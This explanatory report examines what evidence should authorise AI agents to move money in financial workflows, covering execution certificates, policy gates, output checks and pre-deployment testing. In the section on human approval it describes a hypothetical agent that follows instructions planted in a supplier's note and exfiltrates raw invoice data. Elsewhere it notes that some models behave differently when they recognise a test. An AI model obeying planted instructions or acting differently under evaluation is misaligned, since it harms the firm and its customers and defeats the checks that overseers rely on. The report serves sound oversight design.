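# What certificate should authorise an AI agent to act in a live financial workflow

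## What it means for an agent to enter a live financial workflow

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program that answers text with text) that can also plan a series of steps and carry them out by calling other software. If that software is a company's payment system or a broker's order desk, the agent can spend money. Banks, brokers and ordinary companies began to allow this on a noticeable scale in 2026, and each must decide what evidence it wants before an agent may act. One family of proposals, most of them from the same year, uses a certificate as this evidence. A certificate here is a record that named conditions hold, which someone other than the agent can check. However, people use the word for quite different documents, and a firm that holds one kind may lack the assurance another kind would give.

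### Agents and workflows

An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in the system built around the model. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) lists four abilities: an agent interprets a goal and breaks it into tasks, calls outside tools and data, tracks its state between steps, and revises its plan with only partial supervision. In finance, several agents often work in sequence, each passing its output to the next, and Han points out that rearranging them can change the resulting financial action even when the underlying model stays the same. For anyone who has to approve an agent, "the agent" therefore means the whole arrangement of model, tools, instructions and hand-offs, which the model's name alone does not identify.

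A financial workflow is the series of steps an organisation follows to complete a financial task, such as paying bills, granting a loan or placing orders for a client. The workflow is live when a completed step moves money, creates an obligation or changes a record that other people rely on. An agent that pays invented suppliers from a copy of the accounts is still in a test. An effect is any change outside the agent, such as a payment, an order or a commitment to a customer.

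### Four places in the payment of an invoice

Paying a supplier is one of the simplest workflows in finance. When an invoice arrives, someone in accounts checks the supplier, amount, due date and bank account against the purchase order and the delivery record. A manager approves the expense. A clerk enters a payment instruction in the bank's online system, and a second employee releases it if the firm separates duties. The bank sends the money, and the bookkeeper marks the invoice as paid. An agent could take over work at four points.

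| Stage | What the agent does | What changes outside the agent | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Reads the invoice, matches it to the order, fills in a payment form | Nothing, while the form stays a draft | Checks the form and decides whether to pay |
| Recommend | Advises the manager to pay, hold or query | Nothing, until someone follows the advice | Decides whether to pay |
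| Submit | Enters the instruction in the payment system | A pending payment exists | Releases or cancels it |
| Release | Gives the final authorisation | The bank sends the money | Can only try to recover it |

An agent moves from advising to causing an effect when it submits a payment. Before that, its mistakes cost money only if a person acts on them. Once submitted, the payment is in the bank's system and needs only one click to go through.

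The line between drafting and acting is less clear in practice than in a table. An agent that only drafts payments may also have the right to update the supplier file. If it saves a new account number, it has caused an effect without moving money, and every later payment to that supplier may go to the new account, including those a clerk prepares by hand.

Han instead grades agents by how much authority the firm gives them: assist, recommend, act with approval, or act autonomously. In trading, these grades correspond to retrieving market data, proposing trades, submitting approved orders, and executing and adapting alone. They do not correspond exactly to the stages of an invoice, because an agent may release a payment that a manager has approved or one that nobody has looked at. A firm therefore has to decide both how far along the process the agent may go and whose decision it carries out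 there. Han adds that more authority requires more evidence, even if the model is identical. For example, an agent that summarises a loan file leaves the decision to a human reviewer, but if the same agent can refuse the loan, the bank must later be able to explain and review what it did.

### Who lets agents act today

By late 2026 firms had put agents to work on both sides of the line, under uneven permissions. The closest match to the invoice process is a pilot that the payments-software company BILL launched in October with Visa and Billtrust. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the companies describe it as the first live pilot in which agents start and complete invoice payments through supplier portals, the websites where suppliers' customers pay. The pilot covers invoices that the buyer has already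 approved, so the agent does not decide whether to pay. Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before admitting it to a portal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), while agents from Melio, another payments company, work through suppliers' existing billing systems with no new enrolment. Demand looks moderate so far. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses by PYMNTS and the firm Velera, 21% wanted AI from their financial institution to pay bills, and 31% wanted it to keep track of them.

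Retail brokers have gone further. At the end of September, Robinhood began opening trading agents, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes instructions ranging from a $200 purchase of Ford stock to a strategy that runs overnight. The agent gets a dedicated account, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time and require it to seek approval before each transaction. Robinhood reports over 150,000 accounts from an earlier version for technical users, and nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. If those accounts produced all the transactions, each would average about 200 a day, more than most people would confirm one by one. It is unsettled who would bear the loss from a bad trade, and Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent does not amount to giving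 financial advice. eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

The large American banks have mostly refused to let outside agents move customers' money. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said so within one week in October, although authorised connectors may still read balances. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relies largely on unnamed sources, describes banks finding agents inside accounts whose owners had handed over their login details. Many of the banks cannot tell whether such an agent is following its user's instructions. One executive described struggling to tell an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had got in on its own.

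Banks also have a financial motive for refusing outside agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports a calculation by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. An agent that moves idle cash into higher-interest accounts threatens those savings even if it behaves safely. JPMorgan and Schwab are also developing their own tools. The refusals are therefore rather weak evidence about how dangerous outside agents are. Bank of America's stated conditions are more informative. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and it wants to know who is liable for a payment that an AI authorised.

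Firms allow agents to do more when they run them or admit them on their own terms. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY and DBS use agents for back-office work but limit their autonomy. One agent at BNY can read a fund manager's e-mail about an unsettled transfer and retrieve the records. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International has introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions.

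### "No certificate, no execution"

All of these firms have some rule about what an agent may do. In May, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) raised the separate question, in *No Certificate, No Execution*, of whether anything checks the rule before each act and records the check. The three Columbia University engineers were considering deployments such as the finance agents that OpenAI and PwC were building for chief financial officers, with payments and treasury among the tasks. They observe that a bad recommendation is an informational failure, whereas a bad execution can move money, expose data or create liability for the institution. They conclude that an agent's proposed action should go ahead only if it carries a certificate that someone can check. Their proposal rests on four ideas.

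The *policy* is the full set of rules an action must satisfy: law, the client's mandate, risk limits, and access rules. It needs a stated version because a payment that last month's rules allowed may break this month's.

The *trace* is the structured record of the steps, sources, tool calls, approvals and calculations behind an action. It exists before execution as a proposal and afterwards as a history of what the agent did. The certifier examines the whole trace because steps that each pass a check can still break a limit together.

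The *certifier* compares the proposed trace with the policy, then issues a certificate, refuses one, or escalates the case to a human or a stronger reviewer. Liu Yanglet and colleagues call it a "Permissibility Machine" and allow it to be a rule engine, a human reviewer, an outside auditor or a cryptographic proof system. They insist that it be separate from the agent, whose own account of its conduct, however fluent, does not count as a certificate.

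The *gate* is the point in the system where an action fails unless it has a valid certificate. The design lets the agent reach the payment software only through the gate.

In symbols, let *L*<sub>G</sub> be the set of traces the agent can propose and *L*<sub>cert</sub> the set the certifier will approve. The traces that can execute are those in both:

*L*<sub>exec</sub> = *L*<sub>G</sub> ∩ *L*<sub>cert</sub>

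The policy permits another set of traces, *L*<sub>Π</sub>. If the certifier approves only traces in that set (*L*<sub>cert</sub> ⊆ *L*<sub>Π</sub>) and nothing can bypass the gate, then the system authorises only traces that the policy permits. The proof takes two lines, and all the practical difficulty is in making the two conditions true. A certifier can satisfy the first condition and still refuse many payments that the policy allows.

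The principle allows scrutiny to vary with the act. Liu Yanglet and colleagues sketch six tiers, from logging alone for a step with no outside effect to review by humans, external bodies or regulators where the liability is very large. On their scale, releasing a supplier payment would fall in the second-highest tier, for regulated or irreversible actions, and would need evidence of authorisation, policy compliance and risk checks. Drafting the same payment would also need some scrutiny if the agent has to read sensitive records to do it. They present this as a framework, "not a completed verification stack", and support it with definitions, short proofs and worked illustrations. Other evidence is needed to judge whether a bank could run such a gate at tolerable cost.

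### Three certificates and two kinds of entry

Three documents compete for the name of certificate in this field.

- An *agent certificate*, which a certifier issues before deployment, records that a given version of an agent passed stated tests for a stated scope of work.
- An *authority credential* is a signed statement of who the agent is, for whom it acts and within what limits; a mandate from a customer is one kind.
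- An *execution certificate* records that one particular proposed action satisfies the policy in force, and some papers call it a receipt.

Agent certificates, credentials and execution certificates last for different lengths of time. An agent certificate covers one version of the agent, so it may no longer hold if the model or tools change. A credential lasts until it expires or its issuer withdraws it. An execution certificate covers a single action. One can also include another. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose that the certificate for an action include proof of the agent's identity and authority.

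Which of them a firm needs depends partly on what it means by entry. Entering a workflow can mean admission, as when Billtrust verifies BILL's agent and lets it into a portal. It can also mean permission for each act inside the workflow, which is closer to what a Robinhood customer controls by requiring confirmation of every trade. The big American banks don't admit outside agents to any role that would let them move money, so the banks don't yet have to decide whether to permit individual acts. Checking the wording of a payment instruction settles neither admission nor permission, and regulators hold the firm responsible for both.

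Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department proposes to pay a supplier's 48,200-euro invoice just after the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent has passed its tests and holds a valid mandate to pay this supplier, but neither fact shows whether the new account belongs to the supplier or to a thief.

The example is invented, but the risk already exists. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, warned in a report that AI lets criminals impersonate others and take over accounts at speed and scale. PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026) notes that when a supplier's account changes, the sending bank has two things to verify before it releases the money, one of which concerns the name on the new account.

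## Why approving an output does not authorise an action

The simplest control on the 48,200-euro payment is to check what the agent has written. Output approval means checking that a model's text is accurate, safe or well formed, but not whether anyone has authorised the resulting action. A program can compare the figures with the invoice, a filter can block forbidden content, a second language model can grade the first, or a person can read the result and click to approve it. These checks catch mistakes, but a payment form without mistakes can still describe a payment that the firm forbids.

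### What the payment form leaves out

Suppose the form passes its check because it names the right supplier, has an account number in a valid format and shows the same amount as the invoice. The firm might still forbid the payment for at least four reasons that don't appear on the form.

An approval may be stale by the time the agent acts. Suppose a manager approves an invoice on Monday, when the supplier file holds the old bank account, and the agent enters the new account on Tuesday. The approval is genuine, but it covers a different payment. Liu Yanglet and colleagues list this as a separate failure, in which a person approves one version of an action and the agent then changes the beneficiary, the amount or the source.

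The account number may come from a source that the agent had no right to rely on. If the firm accepts new bank details only after phoning the supplier, using a number copied from an e-mail breaks the rule even if the number is correct. A written claim can also be true when the work behind it is unacceptable. Liu Yanglet and colleagues describe an agent that correctly writes that a company's gross margin improved, but cites filings that do not exist or compares figures from different periods.

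The invoice may take the agent over its daily limit. If the agent can pay out 100,000 euros a day and has already paid 60,000, paying this invoice would bring the total to 108,200. The form shows only the 48,200 for this invoice, which looks well within the limit.

Circumstances may also have changed since the agent filled in the form. A clerk may have paid the invoice by hand, or the warehouse may have reported that half the goods never arrived.

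A firm could extend its output check to include the time and content of the approval, the origin of the account number, the day's running total and the present status of the invoice. That would work, but the firm would then be certifying the trace, even if it still called this an output check, because the difference lies in how much of the workflow the check covers.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden sequence

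Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove that checking actions one at a time is not enough to enforce limits. Under some policies, every action in a trace can be permissible by itself while the whole trace is not, a result they call non-compositionality. One example is enough to prove that such cases exist, and they construct two.

In the trading example, an agent buys shares in a single sector. Let *e*<sub>t</sub> be the sector's share of the portfolio after order *t*, and *q*<sub>t</sub> the amount that order *t* adds to that share, so *e*<sub>t</sub> = *e*<sub>t−1</sub> + *q*<sub>t</sub>. The check on each order requires *q*<sub>t</sub> ≤ 10 percentage points. The portfolio policy requires *e*<sub>t</sub> ≤ 20% at all times. The portfolio starts with no holdings in the sector, and the agent places three orders that each add 10 points.

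| Order | Exposure added | Passes the order limit | Total exposure | Within the 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | Yes | 10% | Yes |
| 2 | 10 points | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| 3 | 10 points | Yes | 30% | No |

The third order can be an exact copy of the first, so a check that examines only the order must give both the same result. Approving both lets the agent break the cap, and refusing both blocks a purchase that the policy allows. Checking the orders more carefully doesn't help, because the two are identical.

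In the other example, a policy allows at most five queries to a table of identity records within a set period. Each query from a logged-in user passes its own access check, so an agent can make six in that period and break the policy without failing a check. Its final answer may contain no personal data, so a filter on the answer would not detect the violation.

Many rules, such as a ban on paying a named company, can be checked one action at a time. Liu Yanglet and colleagues claim only that some important kinds of rule depend on history, including budgets, exposure caps and requirements that approval come before execution. They state the principle that a certifier can certify only what its memory lets it distinguish. The 20% cap needs only one running total, while checking where an account number came from needs a fuller record.

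*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap with cases closer to office work. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, but makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. In another example, an insurer refers any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the case passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but nobody repeats the check, and the insurer issues an automatic quote to a customer with $285,000 of losses.

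Kurady and colleagues accept that moving the check to the end works for a single quantity. When several quantities settle at different stages, though, there may be no one point late enough to check them all. A check that carries totals forward from earlier steps is already a check on the trace.

Their hardest case involves judgement. An insurer escalates any application with three or more serious irregularities, and the agent that reads the file finds four. One later step corrects an address, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a floor-area discrepancy as too small to matter. The escalation program then counts one irregularity and lets the application through. Each step did only its own job, but together they produced a decision that none of them was authorised to make. All these examples are constructed, so they show how such failures work but not how often they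 happen.

### When a person approves only the next step

Whether it is enough to ask a person to confirm each action depends on what that person sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice lines into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the file was made.

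They tested this on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the next step | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
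| The same facts, with the consequence linked to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Rearranging the same facts reduced wrong approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The participants were unpaid recruits from social media judging invented scenarios, so a trained payments clerk may do better, or may do worse after hundreds of prompts in a day. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people wrongly approved 7 out of 30 actions with the log and 7 out of 30 with the rearranged display.

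### A correct answer that had lost its permission

Permission to act on a text can disappear even when the text stays the same. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from the customer-service system of an unnamed digital-asset platform. A customer asked how to reset identity verification. The agent found the company's procedure, which ruled out a reset in restricted jurisdictions, and used it to give a correct answer. Several turns later, after a discussion of account recovery, the customer asked again, and the agent retrieved the same document and gave practically the same answer.

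Both answers would pass a check on facts and sources, but Tang and colleagues count the first as acceptable and the repeat as unauthorised. By the time of the repeat, the customer had an unresolved problem, and the agent needed a new decision about how to respond, possibly by passing the case to a person.

The damage here seems slight, and the researchers judged it a failure by rules they applied afterwards. A second failure at the platform looks more damaging. The agent quoted a customer a fee from a general price list, although the actual fee depended on the customer's account tier and the agent's information about that tier was missing or out of date. In the remaining case, a repeated enquiry from a restricted jurisdiction moved to the next stage of a process without the information needed to route it to the right person.

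These are the only three production failures in the paper, and the only ones the platform cleared for publication. They are therefore not a sample, and Tang and colleagues do not estimate how common such failures are. A second analyst confirmed that the platform's system at the time intercepted none of the three.

They do sort the ways in which useful information passes for permission into six patterns.

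| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal hardening | A tentative signal becomes a firm claim or instruction | "Momentum is strong" turns into "buy now" |
| Evidence staleness | The agent uses information after it has expired | It calculates available margin from a snapshot taken before the portfolio changed |
| Coverage debt hiding | Confident prose covers for missing evidence | It cites a backtest that lacks assumptions about trading costs |
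| Receipt misuse | A record of progress serves as permission | It treats money reserved for an order as authority to send the order |
| Dialogue-to-policy deployment | A vague remark becomes an enforced rule | Someone says to relax loss checks after hours, without saying which losses or for how long |
| Authority drift across turns | The agent reuses permission after the situation has changed | It repeats a buy recommendation after major news |

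Output checks could catch some of these. Signal hardening often shows in the wording, and a program can find stale figures if it has the expiry time of each piece of evidence. A fact-checker with current account data might well have stopped the wrong fee quote. Receipt misuse and authority drift are harder to catch, because every statement in the text may be true. For those, Tang and colleagues propose a receipt tied to the exact action, which a gate checks again just before the action takes effect.

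### What output checks do well

Output checks are still necessary. Every rule about permission relies on facts, so a 20% cap protects nobody if the agent has miscalculated the exposure. Many agents only write reports for people to read, and accuracy is most of what a firm needs from these agents. Where an official record exists, software can check a figure against it very reliably.

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind. They started from 190 wrong answers that AI agents had given to questions about company finances and sorted them by cause. In 76.3% of cases, the evidence was missing, wrong or unsupported. In another 16.8%, the agent used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Incompatible figures accounted for 4.2%, wrong periods for 1.6%, and arithmetic or accounting errors for only 1.1%. Repeating the agents' calculations would therefore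 have caught very few of the errors. One agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for 2024. Another calculated a change of −6 but reported an increase of $6 million.

FinVerify has a check for each of the five causes. A language model first identifies the figures behind an answer and quotes the evidence for each. An ordinary program discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence, and fixed rules determine which of the five checks apply. FinVerify accepts the answer if every applicable check passes and rejects it if any check establishes a violation. If the evidence is insufficient, it abstains.

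For example, an agent gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million. The four items behind this number added up correctly and all appeared in the filing. But the company's filed formula has a fifth item, $4,804 million of inventory, which brings the total to $13,750 million, so FinVerify rejected the answer.

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and coverage is the share of answers on which FinVerify reached a verdict. The last column gives the precision of a language model acting as judge.

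| Test set | Answers (wrong) | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Coverage | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 (190) | 21 | 76.7% | 81.2% | 56.4% |
| FinQA | 600 (117) | 49 | 89.0% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| TAT-QA | 600 (59) | 43 | 92.1% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 (22) | 4 | 87.9% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
| XBRLFiling | 600 (99) | 1 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

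FinVerify performed very well on XBRLFiling, where questions ask for subtotals in company accounts that it can recompute from data filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The judge's precision was nearly as high, but it rejected 247 correct answers, while FinVerify rejected 17. On FinQA and TAT-QA, where the only evidence is a passage and a table, FinVerify caught few of the wrong answers.

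The Agent Finance Reasoning set is closest to a live agent's work because it contains multi-step analyses. FinVerify accepted 90 of the set's answers, 21 of which were wrong, and it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct ones. These results may overstate its performance, because the five error categories come from the same wrong answers that Guan and colleagues then used to test it. The judge also had less evidence than FinVerify, so the comparison between them is not quite fair.

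Long documents are harder to approve as a whole. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,440 memos that four AI agents wrote about 30 companies over 12 quarters, working only from official documents. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents. Depending on the agent, the documents contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, but 36.94% to 41.11% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

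This follows from the number of claims in a memo, which averaged between 48 and 63. If each of *n* claims had the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the Codex agent, with 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77%, that gives about 68%. In fact, 37% of its memos contained an error, because the errors clustered, with about three in each affected memo. A reader still can't tell which memos or sentences to distrust.

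Most of the contradicted claims were wrong numbers. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely also found events from outside the reporting period, figures with the wrong size or sign, values taken from the wrong row of a table, and confusion between similar concepts such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. One memo on Home Depot said three times that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

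Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions the program flagged. It is unclear how many errors the program missed, because the paper's audit of claims marked as verified still has placeholders instead of results.

Luo and colleagues rightly distinguish the memos from the three buy orders. A memo fails because at least one of its claims is wrong, so a perfect fact-checker would repair every memo. It would still let all three orders through, because nothing is wrong with any of them.

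For the same reason, a correct claim does not authorise an action. FinVerify could confirm a fund's exposure exactly without establishing whether the client's mandate allows another purchase. A fact-checker can establish that the amount on the supplier's invoice is right, but it cannot supply the manager's approval for the new account. Guan and colleagues describe their system as an aid to human reviewers that does not approve outputs, and they warn that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion.

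### Whether better models would remove the problem

A more capable agent might avoid many of these failures. It could keep a running total of its orders, notice that the bank details had changed since the approval, and ask before paying. An agent that understands the rules should also propose fewer forbidden actions. The error rates above will soon be out of date. Every language-model step in FinVerify, for instance, used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best model now available.

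But a more capable agent may still lack information it needs. Liu Yanglet and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to see a client's mandate, a list of restricted securities or an exposure limit. Suppose two agents trade for the same fund and each sees only its own orders. Both could calculate perfectly and their combined orders could still exceed the cap. Similarly, Kurady and colleagues argue that a check confined to one step, however accurate, cannot detect a violation that depends on other steps. A better model helps if it has the full history, but a simple counter with that history could also have stopped the third buy order.

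Being capable does not give an agent permission either. Even if an agent correctly infers that the manager would approve the new account, the manager has not approved it. Firms divide the work of paying an invoice so that one person's error or fraud cannot go through unchecked. That protection disappears if the party proposing a payment can also approve it, however capable that party is.

A better model is not sufficient, but a separate check may not be worthwhile for every action. If an agent proposed a forbidden payment once in a million attempts, a firm might sensibly let small payments through with a log entry and reserve its checks for payments it could not recover. The firm could also use a strong model as part of the certifier, provided that the certifier is separate from the agent and can see the trace and the policy. To decide how much checking an agent needs, the firm must know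 how often the agent proposes something forbidden, and it can start measuring that in tests before the agent goes live.

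## Testing and certifying the agent before it goes live

Before issuing a certificate, a certifier defines what the agent may do, derives tests from the rules that apply to its work, runs them and decides whether the agent passes. An agent that passes first works alongside staff without the power to act, then handles real money under low limits, and only later takes on its full role. Trading firms have tested their algorithms in much this way for years. Agents are harder to test because they read free text, choose their own steps and often depend on a model that another company can change.

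### Fixing the scope

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe the procedure in unusual detail. They begin with an "operational envelope", which has five components and sets out where and how a certifier has approved the agent to operate. The table gives their example, an agent that looks for money laundering, and applies the same scheme to an agent that pays invoices.

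| Component | What it fixes | Money-laundering analyst | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Actions the agent may take | Flag a transaction, file reports, escalate | Match invoices and submit payments, but not edit the supplier file |
| Domain | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions | One company's supplier invoices |
| Safety properties | Conditions that must hold in every run | Never tell customers that the bank has reported them | Never pay an account that nobody has confirmed |
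| Governance constraints | Rules that limit its decisions | US bank-secrecy regulations | Approval limits, sanctions law |
| Autonomy level | How far it acts alone | L2 | L2 |

The autonomy level is one of four:

- L0, Suggest: the agent recommends, and a human approves every action.
- L1, Plan: the agent proposes a plan, and a human approves the plan.
- L2, Execute: the agent acts within set bounds and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold.
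- L3, Delegate: the agent acts alone within the envelope and reports afterwards.

L2 is a weak safeguard for payments because an agent that believes a thief's e-mail may be too confident to escalate. A firm would do better to have facts such as a new bank account trigger escalation, however confident the agent is.

Tuan and Sanyal require more tests and a higher pass mark at each higher level, which resembles Han's principle that more authority needs more evidence. They publish only one pair of pass marks, so a firm would have to set the others itself.

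A trace complies with the envelope if each step uses a permitted action, stays within the domain and satisfies every safety property and governance constraint. Because this definition applies to each step separately, the agent's recorded state must include running totals. Without them, the envelope could not rule out a third buy order that takes the total over a 20% cap.

### From rules to a verdict

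Tuan and Sanyal derive their tests from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules that a program can read. For each regulation, the procedure generates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect and reject a violation. If the rule contains a number, the procedure also generates cases just above and just below it. It tests whether the agent can calculate and interpret each business measure. For each permitted action, it adds attacks, such as planted instructions, requests for data the agent isn't allowed to see, and pressure to skip a check.

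For the invoice agent, this would mean testing a payment that brings the day's total to exactly 100,000 euros and another that exceeds the limit by one cent. Other tests might change a supplier's bank details after the manager's approval, or send an urgent message from someone posing as the chief executive.

In the proposed system, each scenario runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's actions have no outside effect. A language model judges whether the agent followed the regulations, used terms correctly, stayed in its envelope and resisted manipulation. For payments, an ordinary program could make much of this assessment by comparing the balances in the test accounts with the correct ones. The certifier should also run each scenario several times, because an agent can respond to the same message with different actions.

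The share of scenarios that the agent passes determines the verdict:

| Pass rate | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Approved | The agent may go live |
| 80% to just under 95% | Conditional | A senior human operator must review it first |
| Under 80% | Rejected | The system blocks it |

Tuan and Sanyal call these thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents. An overall pass rate is also a poor basis for approval, because an agent could fail all ten sanctions tests in a suite of 200 scenarios and still score 95%. A certifier should therefore allow no failures on tests for serious errors, such as paying an unconfirmed account, but tolerate some on tests for minor ones, such as asking a clerk an unnecessary question.

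A Trust Certificate records the envelope, the scenarios, the results, the verdict and the date, and carries a digital signature that ties it to the agent's code, the model version and the ontology version. The certificate must expire, and its tests must cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. Tuan and Sanyal describe the program that runs the scenarios and the gate that blocks uncertified agents as proposals. Their platform currently creates tests from templates with manual editing.

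### What the pilot measured

The pilot compared four ways of writing tests. Tuan and Sanyal had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write scenarios under each of these conditions:

- It knew only the agent's role and industry.
- It crossed five user personas with six categories of scenario, an approach similar to a commercial testing product.
- It had eight passages of text from the ontology.
- It had the ontology in structured form, with 30% of the regulatory rules held back to make the test less circular.

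They repeated each condition three times in five settings: fintech, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. That gave 60 suites of 30 scenarios, or 1,800 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 also served as judge and checked the suites against 125 regulatory requirements, 25 for each setting.

They also planted 25 faults in the instructions of test agents to see whether the scenarios would expose them. One fault, for example, allowed a Vietnamese borrower to be 30 days late before a loan left the safest category, when the correct limit is 10 days.

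| How the model wrote the tests | Requirements covered | Faults the suite should expose | Faults exposed when run | Industry specificity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 59% | 48% | 4.59 |
| Personas | 33.1% | 57% | 53% | 4.53 |
| Text passages | 45% | 64% | 57% | 4.62 |
| Structured ontology | 48.3% | 55% | 40% | 4.77 |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than personas did (*p* = 0.0006 after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for multiple comparisons). Its leads over the text passages and the plain prompt were not statistically significant after the correction. A firm that pastes its rulebook into a prompt might therefore do about as well as one that builds an ontology. In US fintech, one of the settings closest to payments, the ontology covered 39% of requirements and the plain prompt 40%. In Vietnamese banking,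 the text passages covered 57% and the ontology 49%.

The ontology's scenarios were also significantly more specific to their industry than the others, but the largest gap was about a quarter of a point. Tuan and Sanyal had decided in advance that only a difference of at least one point would matter in practice. All four methods covered 88% to 91% of the attack categories.

They then repeated the experiment with two other models writing the scenarios, for a total of 5,400. The ontology again beat personas, by 11.2 percentage points with Gemma 4 26B and 14.4 with Qwen 2.5 72B, but its coverage was lower, at 40.3% and 30.1%. All three models are well behind the best now available, and a current model would probably cover more.

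**These coverage figures measure the tests, not the safety of any agent.** A figure of 48.3% means just under half of the requirements had at least one scenario that tested them. An agent could fail every scenario without changing the figure. The figure is still far below the 95% that the certificate requires. The small suites probably explain part of the shortfall, because 30 scenarios leave little room for two cases on each of 25 requirements.

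The planted faults are arguably more informative, since a certifier mainly needs to know whether the tests would catch a defective agent. The best method exposed 57% of the faults when the tests ran, and the structured ontology exposed 40%. The methods did not differ significantly in the share of faults their test suites should have exposed. An agent with one of these faults would have had a good chance of passing, whichever method the certifier chose.

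No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate needed for approval. Tuan and Sanyal disclose that one of them designed both the ontology and the checklist used to measure coverage, and that Tuan founded the company behind the platform. The same model wrote the original scenarios and judged them, so its judgements may be biased towards its own work.

### Admitting the agent in stages

Tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that if the ontology omits a regulation, every test suite derived from it will miss that regulation too. Real work also includes unexpected cases, such as an invoice in two currencies or a supplier that has just merged with another. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an artificial test is weaker evidence than good behaviour on real cases.

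Shadow running helps with both problems. The agent receives real cases and proposes actions, but staff still do the work and nobody carries out its proposals. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode at a mid-sized Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for money-laundering risk. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The cause was a faulty rule for converting names to the Latin alphabet, which dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Tuan and Sanyal credit their simulation gate with finding the faulty rule, but elsewhere they describe the gate as a proposed design, so the details are a little unclear.

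Even a perfect record on 27 cases would have shown rather little. If an agent handles *n* representative cases without a failure, its true failure rate *p* could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as the solution to

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. For 27 cases, that is about one failure in ten. After 300 clean cases the bound falls to 1%, and after 3,000 to 0.1%. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month and will accept at most one wrong payment a month would need about three months of flawless shadow running.

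A high rate of agreement with staff can hide an agent's failure to catch rare events. Very few new customers are on a sanctions list, so an agent that never flagged anyone would agree with the staff almost every time. The firm should mix known matches into the real cases and count the agent's results on them separately.

Shadow running also hides errors that build up. Because staff do the real work, each new case starts from accounts that people have kept in order. An agent that records a payment incorrectly on Monday doesn't have to work with its own mistake on Tuesday. Only live running tests that, and the firm can limit its losses with a low payment cap and frequent checks, which are equally important. If the agent can pay out 5,000 euros a day and someone compares its payments with the bank's records each morning, the firm can lose about 5,000 euros before anyone notices. With a comparison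 only every 30 days, it could lose 150,000 euros.

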